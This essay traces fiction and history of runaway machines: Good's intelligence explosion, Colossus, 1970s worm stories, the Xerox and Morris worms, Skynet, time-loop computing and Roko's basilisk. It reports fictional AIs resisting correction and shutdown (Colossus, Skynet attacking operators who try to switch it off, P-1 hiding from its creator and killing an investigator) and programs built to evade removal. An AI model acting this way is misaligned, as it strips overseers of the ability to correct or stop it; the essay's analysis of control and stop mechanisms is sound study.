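Near the end of both versions, Colossus orders people to build a larger computer, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film. A year before the novel appeared, Good had explained why the process might not stop at one successor. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

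The argument is strongest on how the series would begin. If people can build a machine that is better than they are at building machines, it would be strange if the machine could build nothing better. How quickly the series would continue is much less certain. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years,

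so the machines could go through any number of redesigns in less than two years. But if each redesign takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, ten of them take 1,023 years. Good's definition doesn't settle which of these is closer to the truth.

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is peculiar because it has people asking the machine how to control it. Advice from a cooperative machine could be very useful, but people would have no reason to trust advice from an uncooperative one, and they may not be clever enough to check it.

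Six years earlier, Good (1959) had written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that such an explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Colossus shows why this might not be enough. It faithfully pursues an aim that its builders chose for humanity's benefit, but it is not docile, and it refuses every order that would let people correct its idea of what serving them means.

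Right after the condition about docility, Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He then mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He didn't think this would prevent an explosion, since even a selfish machine could go on improving itself piece by piece. These remarks show that Good knew the fiction and thought it was ahead of his colleagues, but not that he got the argument from it. He had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, during the Second World War, and could equally have begun thinking about such machines there. One of Bletchley's code-breaking machines was called Colossus, but it was still secret when Jones published his novel, so the shared name is probably a coincidence.

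Later writers have often quoted the argument without the condition. Gizmodo, in an extract from James Barrat's book about AI risk, says Good's reasoning is rarely left out of discussions of AI, and Vernor Vinge quoted it in his essay on the singularity. But the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ends its quotation at the last invention people need ever make, leaving out the words about docility. The omission is surprising because MIRI's founders went on to make controlling such machines their main concern.

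Good opened his paper by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century. In 1998, in an unpublished note about his life that Barrat later made public, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". He believed that competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The governments in *Colossus* similarly build their computers out of fear of each other.

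## Brunner's tapeworm and the first computer worms

Colossus is hard to stop partly because nobody can get inside the mountain that houses it. In the 1970s several writers imagined programs that are hard to stop because they spread back to cleared machines before people can clear the rest. 3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022) counts at least five stories from that decade that described computer viruses and worms before real ones became common. Gregory Benford, David Gerrold, John Brunner and Thomas J. Ryan wrote the best-known examples. In three of the four, the program spreads because a person wrote it to, and only Ryan's program comes to care about its own survival.

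### Two programs called VIRUS

Benford published "The Scarred Man" in the magazine *Venture* in May 1970, and later reprinted it with an afterword in *The Scarred Man Returns*. In the story, an ambitious executive named Sapiro and his brother-in-law Garner, a mathematician, hide a program in one of their employer's computers. It dials telephone numbers at random and hangs up whenever a person answers. When a computer of the same type answers, the program sends it a copy of itself, which starts dialling too. The copies also use a few seconds of computing time and charge them to whichever customer's job is running.

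Garner calculates that half of the company's computers in North America will have the program, which Sapiro calls VIRUS, within five months. The two men resign, set up as consultants, and charge huge fees to remove it with a cure Sapiro calls VACCINE. They never run out of customers, because a clean machine can catch VIRUS again from any machine they haven't treated.

The narrator compares this to his boyhood plan for an army of wind-up toys, each of which would wind up the next. The plan failed because no toy could pass on as much energy as it received. VIRUS doesn't run down, because its computing is charged to other people's accounts. Von Neumann's self-copying machine needed a reservoir of parts. A computer network is a similar reservoir for programs, with storage and electricity that somebody else has paid for.

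Benford's story is about fraud, and nobody in it loses control of VIRUS. Its makers can remove it from any machine they visit, and they get into trouble only because Garner betrays Sapiro to the company.

Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) is mainly about an intelligent computer, but one character tells an anecdote about another program called VIRUS. Steve Bellovin (1992), in *Re: Viruses DO belong here!*, a post to an online newsgroup, quoted the passage at length. This VIRUS also dials at random. After copying itself into a second computer, however, it erases itself from the first, so there is only ever one copy. Then a bad telephone line garbles the program, and the garbled version lacks the instruction to erase itself. If every copy reaches one new computer a day, the number of copies on successive days is

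with the instruction: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

without it: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, …

After twenty days the garbled version would have more than a million copies, if there were that many computers to call. Von Neumann had noted that an accidental change in a machine's description passes to its offspring, and Gerrold made such a change the cause of a disaster. According to Eugene Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), the inventor of VIRUS had also planned to sell a VACCINE, but it stops working once VIRUS has mutated. People lose control in Gerrold's anecdote because of a transmission error, and the garbled program has no more purpose than the original.

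Gerrold very probably knew Benford's story. Both men used the names VIRUS and VACCINE and the idea of random telephone calls, and Gerrold's character mentions a science-fiction writer who wrote a story about such a program. The date of Gerrold's passage is less certain. Tim May (1994), in *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, recalled reading that Gerrold and his publisher had cut it from the first printing and restored it after Brunner's novel made people curious about worms, but he warned that his memory might be faulty. Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, however, reported to the American Dialect Society's mailing list that the *Oxford English Dictionary* dates this use of "virus" to Gerrold's novel in 1972.

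Benford says he got the idea for his story, the first about a self-copying program, from one he wrote himself at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California. In his afterword he recalls noticing that stray pieces of faulty code sometimes travelled with the programs researchers sent one another. He wrote a few lines designed to attach themselves to other programs, found them in a lot of unrelated code by the next day, and sent a message telling people what to delete.

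Benford's two accounts don't quite agree. In the afterword, he says he first tried the trick on the laboratory's own system and only later on ARPANET, the network that grew into the Internet. In *Catch Me If You Can*, an essay for Communications of the ACM, he says he used ARPANET from the start. He offers no witness or surviving copy in either account. He also claims that Brunner and Gerrold took the idea from him. This fits Gerrold much better than Brunner, whose program has a different name and structure. Benford thought that someone was bound to invent computer viruses, since the idea needs only a simple analogy with biology.

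### Brunner's tapeworm and Ryan's P-1

*The Shockwave Rider* (1975) is set in an America where the government and corporations keep everyone's records on a single network. Brunner's hero, Nickie Haflinger, escapes them by typing new identities for himself into the network. Programs called tapeworms are already common. A passage in the dictionary file *worm n* calls them "one of the oldest tricks in the store" and describes one that a man released out of spite. It moves through the network whenever somebody enters his enemy's credit code.

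Haflinger's last tapeworm is much more ambitious: it makes public the information that officials and companies have been hiding. It consists of many segments, and the network keeps spare copies of each. If operators disable one segment, the worm finds a duplicate at another station and rebuilds itself. When an official asks for it to be stopped, a technician tells him that this would mean demolishing the network. The government could do that, but it would lose the records and communications it needs to govern.

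Brunner's worm does what its creator, Haflinger, wants rather than rebelling, and Brunner wants the reader to take Haflinger's side. It takes control away from officials who had too much of it. But Haflinger admits that he no longer knows everything in the worm, because it picks up more code as it travels, and he says it can't be killed. If it contained a serious mistake, he would be as helpless as the government. The happy ending depends on his having made no such mistake, which he has no way to check.

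In Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), no friendly author guides the program as it spreads. Gregory Burgess, a Canadian student, writes a program that breaks into computers, copies itself into them and passes on what it has learned from failed attempts. He gives it two tasks, finding more machines and avoiding detection. When it begins to spread, he sends out another program to kill it. The original program stops answering him, so he assumes it has been destroyed.

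Three years later P-1 contacts Burgess. It has spread to almost every computer in the United States, some 20,000 mainframes with a total of 5,800 megabytes of memory, and it can talk. P-1 explains that its two tasks were close enough to hunger and fear to produce a mind once it had enough memory. Like Clarke, Ryan attributes the machine's mind largely to its size, but P-1 begins with goals and a way to learn, which Clarke's telephone network lacked. P-1 later kills an investigator by sending false flight information to his plane. The army attacks the building where P-1 has established itself, and an explosion destroys everything inside, but in the last scene a terminal at Burgess's old university prints a message from it.

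Brunner's worm copies itself to serve Haflinger's goal of publishing secrets, while P-1 does so for its own survival. Burgess never asked for a program that would defend its life, but he did ask for one that would hide from people trying to remove it, and P-1 treats him as one of them when he changes his mind. The most useful detail in the novel may be his failed test, in which he takes silence as proof that the program has stopped, even though he has told it to hide.

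One reader who knew a mainframe operating system well found the book "too far-fetched" in 1977, as they recall in *Fiction->History*, a message to an Internet history mailing list. The plot needs many administrators who approve bills without reading them and never compare notes. The same reader now thinks of P-1 as a worm like the one that spread across the Internet in 1988.

### The Xerox worm

The first programs named after Brunner's tapeworm were designed to be harmless. John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, which had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network. Most of the Altos were idle at night except for running a memory test, and the two researchers wanted to use this spare capacity. *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980) gave an early summary. The full account, *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), opens with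 Haflinger's boast about his tapeworm.

A Xerox worm was a distributed program made of segments, each on a different Alto. To grow, a segment checked whether another Alto was idle. If so, the segment sent it a request to restart and load a program over the network, then supplied a copy of itself. The Alto had to accept the request, and nothing on the network could take over an Alto while somebody was using it. Anyone who wanted an Alto back could restart it. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software for writing to disks, so a worm could not damage files left in a machine.

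Segments reported to one another regularly. If one fell silent, the rest presumed it dead and gave one of their number the job of finding a replacement. In a worm with n segments, each sends its report to the n − 1 others, so every round of reports takes

n(n − 1) messages.

Three segments need only 6 messages, but 100 would need 9,900. This seldom mattered, because three or four segments were enough to keep a worm running when it lost a machine.

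One of the worms did nothing except stay running. Another displayed a cartoon of the day on screens throughout the building. A third was an alarm clock that telephoned people at the time they had chosen. It kept its list of calls on several machines so that one machine's failure wouldn't stop the calls. Others helped draw animations and test the network's connections, using as many as 120 machines.

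Early in their work, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and returned to find dozens of Altos apparently crashed. If somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm found the machine, loaded its program and crashed it again. They speculated that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines and could no longer start properly. The worm was still short of a segment, so it kept looking for machines and crashed each one it found. Some of the Altos were in locked rooms, and no one could tell which machines were still running the worm. Shoch and Hupp wrote that they began to imagine a scene from Brunner, with people running around the building after a worm that had already moved on.

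The researchers had worried about something like this, so they had built an emergency escape into every worm. A separate program could send out a special packet that made all worms stop, whatever else they were doing. They used it and every worm stopped, but about 100 machines had crashed, and somebody had to restart each one in person.

This program really did run out of control, but its makers regained control as soon as they sent the packet, so this mild incident falls well short of both the 2025 and the 2026 definitions of loss of control. Haflinger could have built the same command into his tapeworm but chose not to, because the government would have used it. Shoch and Hupp already knew his story, and it may have encouraged their precaution, but they don't say where their worry came from.

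They found other ways for a worm to grow too large. Suppose that a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and somebody disconnects the cable in the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as failed and starts a replacement on another machine. When somebody reconnects the cable, there are two worms of two segments each, occupying four machines instead of the intended two. Cutting the connection makes the program grow because each segment carries the instructions for replacing the rest.

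Shoch and Hupp responded by making segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that repeatedly received nothing from the others would shut itself down, on the assumption that it was the faulty one. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew beyond a set limit. After this testing, they reported, the worms ran flawlessly until someone stopped them on purpose, in one case after more than a month. An outside monitor and a reliable stop command were enough to control the worms on a network where one organisation owned all the machines and nothing in the programs led them to evade either.

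### What Xerox took from Brunner

Brunner's influence on the name "worm" is unusually clear. Shoch and Hupp quote him twice, and the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, traces the word to his novel by way of Xerox. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction dates this sense to 1975, the year the novel was published.

In their acknowledgements, Shoch and Hupp thank a colleague, S. Weyer, for pointing out the relevance of Brunner's novel when they first experimented with programs that move between machines. This suggests that the experiments came first and that they took a vocabulary from the novel. The work grew out of an effort to measure the network's performance with many machines at once. Russ Cox (2008), in *Worms and Distributed Computations*, also thinks the technical ideas probably predate Brunner's book. Shoch and Hupp had also compared such a program to the monster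 in the film *The Blob*, which grows by absorbing whatever it reaches, and they recommended *The Adolescence of P-1* to readers.

Shoch and Hupp list some of the predecessors. In the early 1970s Bob Thomas, at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, a program that started to print a file on one ARPANET computer, stopped, moved itself to another and continued there. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes left a copy behind, and a second program, Reaper, that moved through the network removing Creepers. A very similar change turns Gerrold's VIRUS from a program that moves between computers into one that multiplies across them, but Tomlinson made his change deliberately and supplied a remedy.

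Brunner influenced what people called these programs, and perhaps how nervously they watched them, more than how the programs worked. Shoch and Hupp described his tapeworm as disturbing and "quite beyond our current capabilities", and took from it the model of a program that moves between machines and replaces its lost parts. Later usage kept only part of this model. Spafford's definition of a worm doesn't require the copies to stay in contact, as the Xerox segments had to, or the program to have permission to use the machines.

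### Cohen's definition and the limits of detection

A virus is code that adds itself to other programs and runs when they run, so unlike a worm, it needs a host. Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, was the first to define the word formally, in the early 1980s. In his definition, which Spafford quotes, a virus infects other programs by "modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself". Cohen credited his adviser, Leonard Adleman, with the term and dated his own first virus to 3 November 1983, although Spafford had heard of one that a student at Texas A&M wrote in early 1982. It is not known whether Adleman had read Gerrold or Benford, and the analogy is simple enough that he could have thought of it himself.

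Cohen's most striking result, which he published in 1984, is that no program can correctly identify every virus. Suppose that someone has written a perfect detector, D. It examines any program and always says correctly whether that program is a virus. Now write another program, P, that contains D and applies it to P itself:

- If D says that P is a virus, P does nothing.
- If D says that P is not a virus, P infects other programs.

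If D classifies P as a virus, P never infects anything, so D is wrong. If D classifies P as not a virus, P spreads, so D is wrong in that case too. Since D could be any detector, no perfect detector exists. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop.

The proof shows only that no detector can be right about every possible program, including programs written to contradict it. This is a much weaker claim than that a program like Brunner's tapeworm can't be killed. A detector can still be right about nearly all the programs that people actually encounter. One that flagged every program would even catch every virus, though nobody would want to use it. The proof also doesn't cover removal. Once people know that a machine has a virus, they can erase its storage and start again from clean copies. They can also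 contain programs that they can't identify, for example by refusing to run anything from outside, just as a busy Alto could reject a worm without identifying it as one.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm began to spread across the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. Robert Tappan Morris, a 22-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, had written it. The Altos at Xerox accepted requests to load a worm, but Morris's worm broke into machines by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords. It then copied itself to each machine and spread from there.

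Spafford says that the worm reached thousands of computers. Newspapers usually gave a figure of 6,000, which is exactly a tenth of the estimated size of the network and is best treated as a rough guess. The worm could run on only two families of machine, so it could not infect most kinds of computer on the Internet. It reached computers at Harvard, Stanford, NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where Benford says he had released a few lines of his own code almost twenty years earlier.

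The worm did its damage by infecting the same machines again and again, until some were running so many copies that they could do nothing else. It had no instructions to destroy files. To limit duplicate copies, Morris had the worm check whether a machine was already running one, in which case one of the two would normally stop. But an administrator could have protected a machine by making it falsely report that it already had the worm, so Morris made the worm ignore the check about one time in seven.

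Morris badly underestimated how often copies of his worm would try to enter a machine that already had one. If this happens 70 times in a night, a one-in-seven exception leaves about ten extra copies running. Each of these tries to enter other machines, which raises the number of attempts everywhere. Morris had added the exception so that people could not easily stop the worm, but it also left him unable to stop it. Without the exception, each machine would have settled at about one copy, and the worm might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

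Researchers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had captured copies of the worm by early the next morning. The Berkeley group had worked out a first set of countermeasures by 5 a.m., less than 12 hours after the discovery, and by 9 p.m. people at Purdue had found a simpler method. The instructions were slow to reach everyone because they travelled over the same network as the worm, and many administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them. Brunner's officials have to choose between living with a worm and destroying their network. Administrators in 1988 faced a brief and much milder version of that choice, and recovered within days.

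Of the fictional programs, Gerrold's garbled VIRUS most closely resembles Morris's worm, since both escaped their creators' control when a limit on their copying failed. P-1 is a less accurate comparison, because the worm couldn't learn, had no goals and couldn't detect that people were trying to remove it. People lost control of thousands of computers because of one badly chosen number in a program far simpler than the minds in fiction. Such a program can't respond when people find its weakness, which is encouraging, but the worm also showed that a machine can get out of control without being intelligent or having aims.

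Most reporters called the program a virus. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), the MIT analysis of the attack, used the same word, as did *Computer `Virus' Infects Nation With Built-In Wile* (Galperin, 1988) in Harvard's student newspaper. The word already frightened people. Coverage of AIDS was at its height in the later 1980s, and Antonio Casilli's *A History of Virulence* describes how the press of those years applied the language of contagion and unsafe behaviour to computing. Public alarm about computer viruses therefore came partly from an actual epidemic, not only from novels.

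*Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?*, a Los Angeles Times article from the week after the attack, reports that Morris's mother called Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* her teenage son's primer on computer viruses and one of the most tattered books in his room. Brunner was pleased. He said it was a public service to remind the authorities how fragile a computerised society is, a point close to the moral of his book. But he claimed only a small part in the attack, comparing his writing to a trail of gunpowder and to a pebble that became a landslide.

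Morris could have learned about worms from many other sources. The Xerox paper had been in print for six years. His father, a computer security expert, had helped devise a game in 1961 in which programs copied themselves and tried to destroy one another. McJones (2019), in *Happy birthday Morris worm*, reports a recollection by Paul Winalski, an engineer at the computer maker DEC, who had accidentally brought down the company's internal network of about 100 machines with a worm in 1980. Winalski says that a project leader told Morris about it when Morris was a summer intern there. The testimony of Morris's mother is good evidence that he read Brunner closely and early, but it can't show that he wouldn't have written a worm without the book. The novel could have taught him that a worm may escape its author's control, since Haflinger says this about his own worm, but nothing in it could have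 taught him how to break into a computer.

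## Skynet and machines that act on their own past

Skynet, the enemy in the *Terminator* films, starts out much like Colossus and ends up much like a worm. James Cameron directed the first two films, in 1984 and 1991, and Jonathan Mostow directed the third in 2003. Each film changes what Skynet is, and therefore what people would have to do to stop it. In all three, Skynet also sends machines into the past. This raises the question of whether a machine could help to bring about its own invention, which Jones and Brunner never had to consider.

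### Three versions of Skynet

Skynet barely appears in *The Terminator* (1984). Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains that it was a network of defence computers, connected to everything and trusted to run it all. Then it "got smart" and "decided our fate in a microsecond". NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* replayed those lines in September 2026. Reese says Skynet saw all people as a threat, including the ones it was supposed to defend. Colossus wants obedience, so it has to announce its terms and leave most people alive. Skynet makes no demands, and the first film adds the fear of an attack that comes too fast for anyone to notice the danger, let alone bargain.

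*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives Skynet a fuller history. A company called Cyberdyne Systems fits its computers to stealth bombers, which then fly perfectly without crews. This persuades Congress to fund Skynet, which takes over strategic defence on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet fires American missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill them. Colossus needed a Soviet partner to threaten the whole world, but Skynet needs only American missiles because it can rely on Russia to retaliate.

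In the 1991 film, people start the war by trying to switch Skynet off, and it attacks to stop them. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls Skynet malevolent and says that serious writers on AI risk worry about indifferent machines instead. His description suits the 1984 Skynet better than the 1991 one, because a machine could protect itself without hating anybody, as Asimov's Machines do.

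By *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), Skynet is software. A virus is spreading through the world's computers, and the general in charge of Skynet lets it into the defence network to clear the infection, but the virus is Skynet itself. John Connor, who is supposed to lead the resistance one day, sets out with the general's daughter to destroy Skynet's core. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Terminator 3*, the bunker they reach in the Sierra Nevada contains equipment too basic to fight Skynet with, and proof that her father lied to get them to shelter. Skynet has no core because it is running on ordinary computers all over the world.

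Space.com's *Terminator 3* credits the writers with recognising that the internet had connected everybody since 1991. The fear of a machine spreading through a network was new to the series but not to fiction, because P-1 had already spread through America's mainframes in a 1977 novel. The idea also fits badly with the rest of the plot. Haflinger's tapeworm was safe because the government couldn't do without the network that carried it, but Skynet starts a nuclear war that would wreck the power stations and cables it depends on. The film never explains what Skynet runs on afterwards.

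### The chip that nobody designed

The first film contains a causal loop. Skynet sends a Terminator, a robot that looks human, back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to John. John sends Reese to protect her. Reese and Sarah fall in love and Reese becomes John's father, so Skynet's attempt to prevent John's birth causes it. In many of the best time-travel stories, the traveller similarly fails to change the past and the failure sets up the journey, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel and Modern Physics*.

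*Terminator 2* reveals a second loop, which produces Skynet itself:

1. In 2029 Skynet sends the Terminator to 1984, with a computer chip in its head.
2. Sarah crushes the Terminator in a hydraulic press, but the damaged chip survives.
3. Cyberdyne gets hold of the chip, and an engineer named Miles Dyson studies it.
4. Dyson uses what he learns to develop a revolutionary processor.
5. Cyberdyne builds Skynet with that processor, and Skynet goes on to build Terminators and send one to 1984.

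Each step has an ordinary cause, yet nobody in the loop works out the design from scratch. Dyson learns it from a chip that exists because he learned it. The chip is broken, so he must work out the rest himself, but nobody invented the parts he copies.

The chip itself doesn't go round the loop. Skynet makes it in the future, and it ends up in pieces in Dyson's laboratory. Only the design goes round, which avoids one difficulty: an object that kept going round would have to leave 2029 exactly as worn as it had been when it reached 1984. A design doesn't wear out, but it does have to come back unchanged. Let x be the design that arrives in 1984, and let f(x) be the design that Skynet eventually sends after everyone has worked from x. The story is consistent only if

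f(x) = x.

Mathematicians call such an x a fixed point of f. Under this condition, the machine can't get a little better each time round the loop, as is popularly thought, because there is only one 1984 and only one version of the chip arrives in it.

There may be more than one fixed point. If no chip arrives and Dyson could never have invented one unaided, Cyberdyne doesn't build Skynet and nobody sends a chip back. That history is also consistent. Every event in the loop can be explained by another event in it, but nothing in the loop explains why it exists at all.

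### Can anyone change the past?

The heroes of *Terminator 2* try to prevent the war by destroying the chip and Dyson's research. In a single consistent history they would have to fail, because Reese grew up in the ruins the war left. They think they have succeeded, but in *Terminator 3* it turns out that they only postponed the war. Either way, August 1997 passes peacefully, which contradicts the history that Reese and the second film's Terminator described. People can therefore change the past in these two sequels, unlike in the first film, which tells a consistent story.

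A changeable past creates its own trouble. If Skynet never exists, nobody sends Reese to 1984, and John should not exist either. Writers can repair this by supposing that a traveller's arrival starts a new history and leaves the old one alone:

Old history: engineers invent the chip → Skynet → a Terminator leaves

New history: the Terminator arrives → Dyson studies its chip → …

If time travel creates a new history, the chip's design has an ordinary origin and there is no loop. Somebody in the old history worked it out, probably slowly, and Dyson got a head start from it. But the John Connor of the old history must then have had a different father. Skynet's plan also becomes pointless for the Skynet that made it, because that Skynet has still lost its war and only a different Skynet in the new history can benefit.

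The films don't settle on either account, and they don't have to. The philosopher Tim Maudlin distinguishes the question of whether a time-travel story can be consistent from the harder question of whether the laws of physics allow paths into the past. A few physicists and computer scientists have studied the second question and asked what a computer could do with such a path.

### Computing with a time loop

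A closed timelike curve is a path that returns to its own starting point in space and time. Some solutions to Einstein's equations contain these curves, but they are not known to exist, as Aaronson and Watrous (2008) note at the start of *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*. The rest of this discussion is about what would follow if such curves existed.

Moravec (1991), in *Time Travel and Computing*, started with the simplest circuits he could think of. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, imagined a "negative delay", a component whose output now is the signal that its input will receive a moment later. Connect it to an amplifier, which passes on whatever it gets, and the signal x must satisfy

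x = x,

which is true of both 0 and 1. The circuit can settle at either. Connect it instead to an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and the signal must satisfy

x = 1 − x.

The signal cannot consistently be either 0 or 1. This is a one-wire version of the grandfather paradox, in which a traveller kills his own grandfather and so is never born to do it. Moravec thought the signal might hover at ½, or that the circuit might not switch on. In *Simple time loops* (Moravec, 1998), he added that the circuit's parts might mysteriously fail.

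He then used the loop to run a procedure F that turns a rough answer into a better one. To find the square root of 2, for example, F can average a guess x with 2/x. An ordinary computer starting from 1 gets 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, and stops when the answer is good enough. Inside a time loop, the number going in has to equal the number coming out, and the only positive number that F leaves unchanged is √2. The loop therefore holds √2 from the start, as precisely as the circuit can store it.

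The same method can find short routes. There are about 60 quadrillion ways to tour 20 cities and return home. Moravec's box receives one tour and measures it. If the tour is shorter than some limit, the box outputs it unchanged; otherwise, it outputs the next tour on a fixed list. The output is sent back in time to become the input, so the two must match, and only a short enough tour meets that condition. Moravec pointed out that a person doing the box's job would see a correct answer appear as if by magic, check it, and send it back to be found. Dyson is in nearly the same position. His chip has also been checked, in a sense, because a design that didn't work could not have led to Skynet.

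Moravec acknowledged that he owed something to fiction. He thought that if messages could change the past, history might keep changing until it reached a stable state, and that the simplest stable state is one in which nobody sends a message. He remarked that fans of the science-fiction writer Larry Niven would recognise this as "Niven's Law". Moravec published the article in the magazine *Extropy* in July 1992. A later message on the Extropians' mailing list, titled *Legitimate time travel proposal*, summarised his inverter circuit, so at least some people outside robotics read it.

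### Deutsch's consistency condition

In the same year as Moravec's article, Deutsch (1991), in *Quantum mechanics near closed timelike lines*, gave the subject a firmer basis. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, required that whatever enters the loop be in the same state as whatever comes out. He showed that quantum mechanics always allows at least one state that meets this condition, even where ordinary reasoning finds a paradox. As Aaronson and Watrous point out, ordinary probability is enough to see why. Suppose that you are born with probability p, and that if you are born, you go back and kill your grandfather. You are then born only if you were not born to prevent it, so

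p = 1 − p,

and p must be ½. Half the time you are born and kill him, and the other half you aren't, so he survives and you are born. The probabilities match at both ends of the loop, though no single sequence of events does.

After dealing with the contradictions, Deutsch turned to a puzzle he thought was much more serious. A traveller goes back and shows a mathematician the proof of a famous theorem. The mathematician publishes it, and the traveller learns it from that publication before setting out, so nobody ever thought of the proof. Dyson's chip poses the same puzzle, although Deutsch doesn't mention the films. He objected that knowledge comes into existence only through evolution or similar processes, in which he included rational thought, whereas the loop produces a finished proof without any such process.

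To prevent this, he proposed that when several states are consistent, the one that occurs is the one with the highest entropy, roughly the most random one. This rule keeps finished answers out of many loops, but not those where the answer is the only consistent state, as in the worst cases he considered. In those cases, he hoped noise would destroy the answer. For an answer n bits long, an error rate of around 1 in 2ⁿ is enough, which for 100 bits is less than one error in 10³⁰. Noise looks less reliable as a safeguard, however, because Aaronson and Watrous show that a computer with a time loop could be designed to tolerate faulty components.

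### How much a time loop could compute

Scott Aaronson and John Watrous showed that such a computer could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position on an n-by-n Go board. Most researchers believe that PSPACE includes problems far harder than route-finding problems like Moravec's.

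Their proof for ordinary computers uses a neat construction. Suppose that a long calculation passes through the stages m₁, m₂ and m₃ and ends in "yes". The machine in the loop carries out only one step each time, and it carries a label with a guess at the answer. When it reaches the last stage, it replaces the label with the real answer and returns to m₁. Depending on the label it starts with, it goes through one of these sequences:

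(m₁, yes) → (m₂, yes) → (m₃, yes) → (m₁, yes)

(m₁, no) → (m₂, no) → (m₃, no) → (m₁, yes)

The first sequence returns to where it started, but the second doesn't because the wrong label is gone by the end. The only consistent contents of the loop are therefore an equal mixture of the three stages in the first sequence, all of which carry the right answer. Even if the calculation had a trillion stages instead of three, anyone who looked at the loop's contents would find "yes" after the machine had taken just one step.

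The loop can solve only problems in PSPACE, because an ordinary computer can imitate it with little memory. The computer applies the machine's rule again and again until the results must be repeating, then reads the label. This may take longer than the age of the universe. The hard part of Aaronson and Watrous's paper was proving that the same limit holds for quantum computers. Even with a time machine, no computer of this kind could solve Turing's problem of telling whether any given program will eventually stop.

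They also rejected the common suggestion that a computer could run for as long as necessary and then send the answer back to the moment it started. A calculation that takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years would still be impractical even if its owner got the result early, because somebody would have to keep the computer running all that time.

### Roko's basilisk

All of these loops need something to travel into the past, even if it is only a single bit. The argument called Roko's basilisk does without that. Roko posted it on LessWrong on 23 July 2010, borrowing ideas from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's co-founder, about how to make decisions when somebody else can predict them. It depends on five premises:

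1. One day there will be an extremely intelligent AI that tries to do as much good as possible.
2. It could do more good if people had built it sooner.
3. It will be able to work out who knew this and failed to help, and to punish them, or detailed simulations of them if they have died.
4. People alive now can predict whether it will do so, and some of them will help to build it if they expect punishment.
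5. The AI therefore benefits from being the kind of machine that punishes, and it will stick to that policy once it exists.

If all five are true, anyone who understands the argument has to help build the AI or risk being punished, and Roko put his readers in that position by telling them about it. The name refers to the basilisk, a mythical monster that kills people who look at it.

Nothing physical goes back in time here. The events run in the usual order:

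people predict the AI → they help to build it → the AI exists → it punishes the others

The punishment can't cause the prediction, because people could make the same prediction about an AI that nobody ever built. The argument has more in common with Multivac's forecast of its own destruction than with Dyson's chip. That forecast nearly came true because of how people reacted to it.

An obvious objection is that the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Once it exists, people have already helped or not helped, and punishing them would use resources without making it exist any sooner. A machine with the goal of doing good would have better uses for those resources, and it would presumably count torture as a harm.

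Decision theorists have a reply, which they usually explain with Newcomb's problem. A player can take two boxes or only the second. The first contains £1,000. The second contains £1,000,000 if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both seems to add £1,000 whatever is in the second. But if the predictor is right with probability p, the average winnings are

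second box only: £1,000,000 × p

both boxes: £1,000 + £1,000,000 × (1 − p)

and the first figure is larger whenever p is above 0.5005. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends taking one box, on the grounds that the player is really choosing a policy and the predictor has already responded to it. Roko applied the same reasoning to the AI. If people can predict its policy, then a policy of punishing might pay off even though each punishment is useless by the time it happens.

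Nuclear deterrence, the reason for building Colossus, has the same structure, because retaliating after an attack saves nobody. The philosopher Gregory Kavka was working on deterrence when he devised a related puzzle in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a painful but harmless toxin the next afternoon. You are paid before the time comes to drink it, so by then you will have no reason to. If you know that in advance, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink it.

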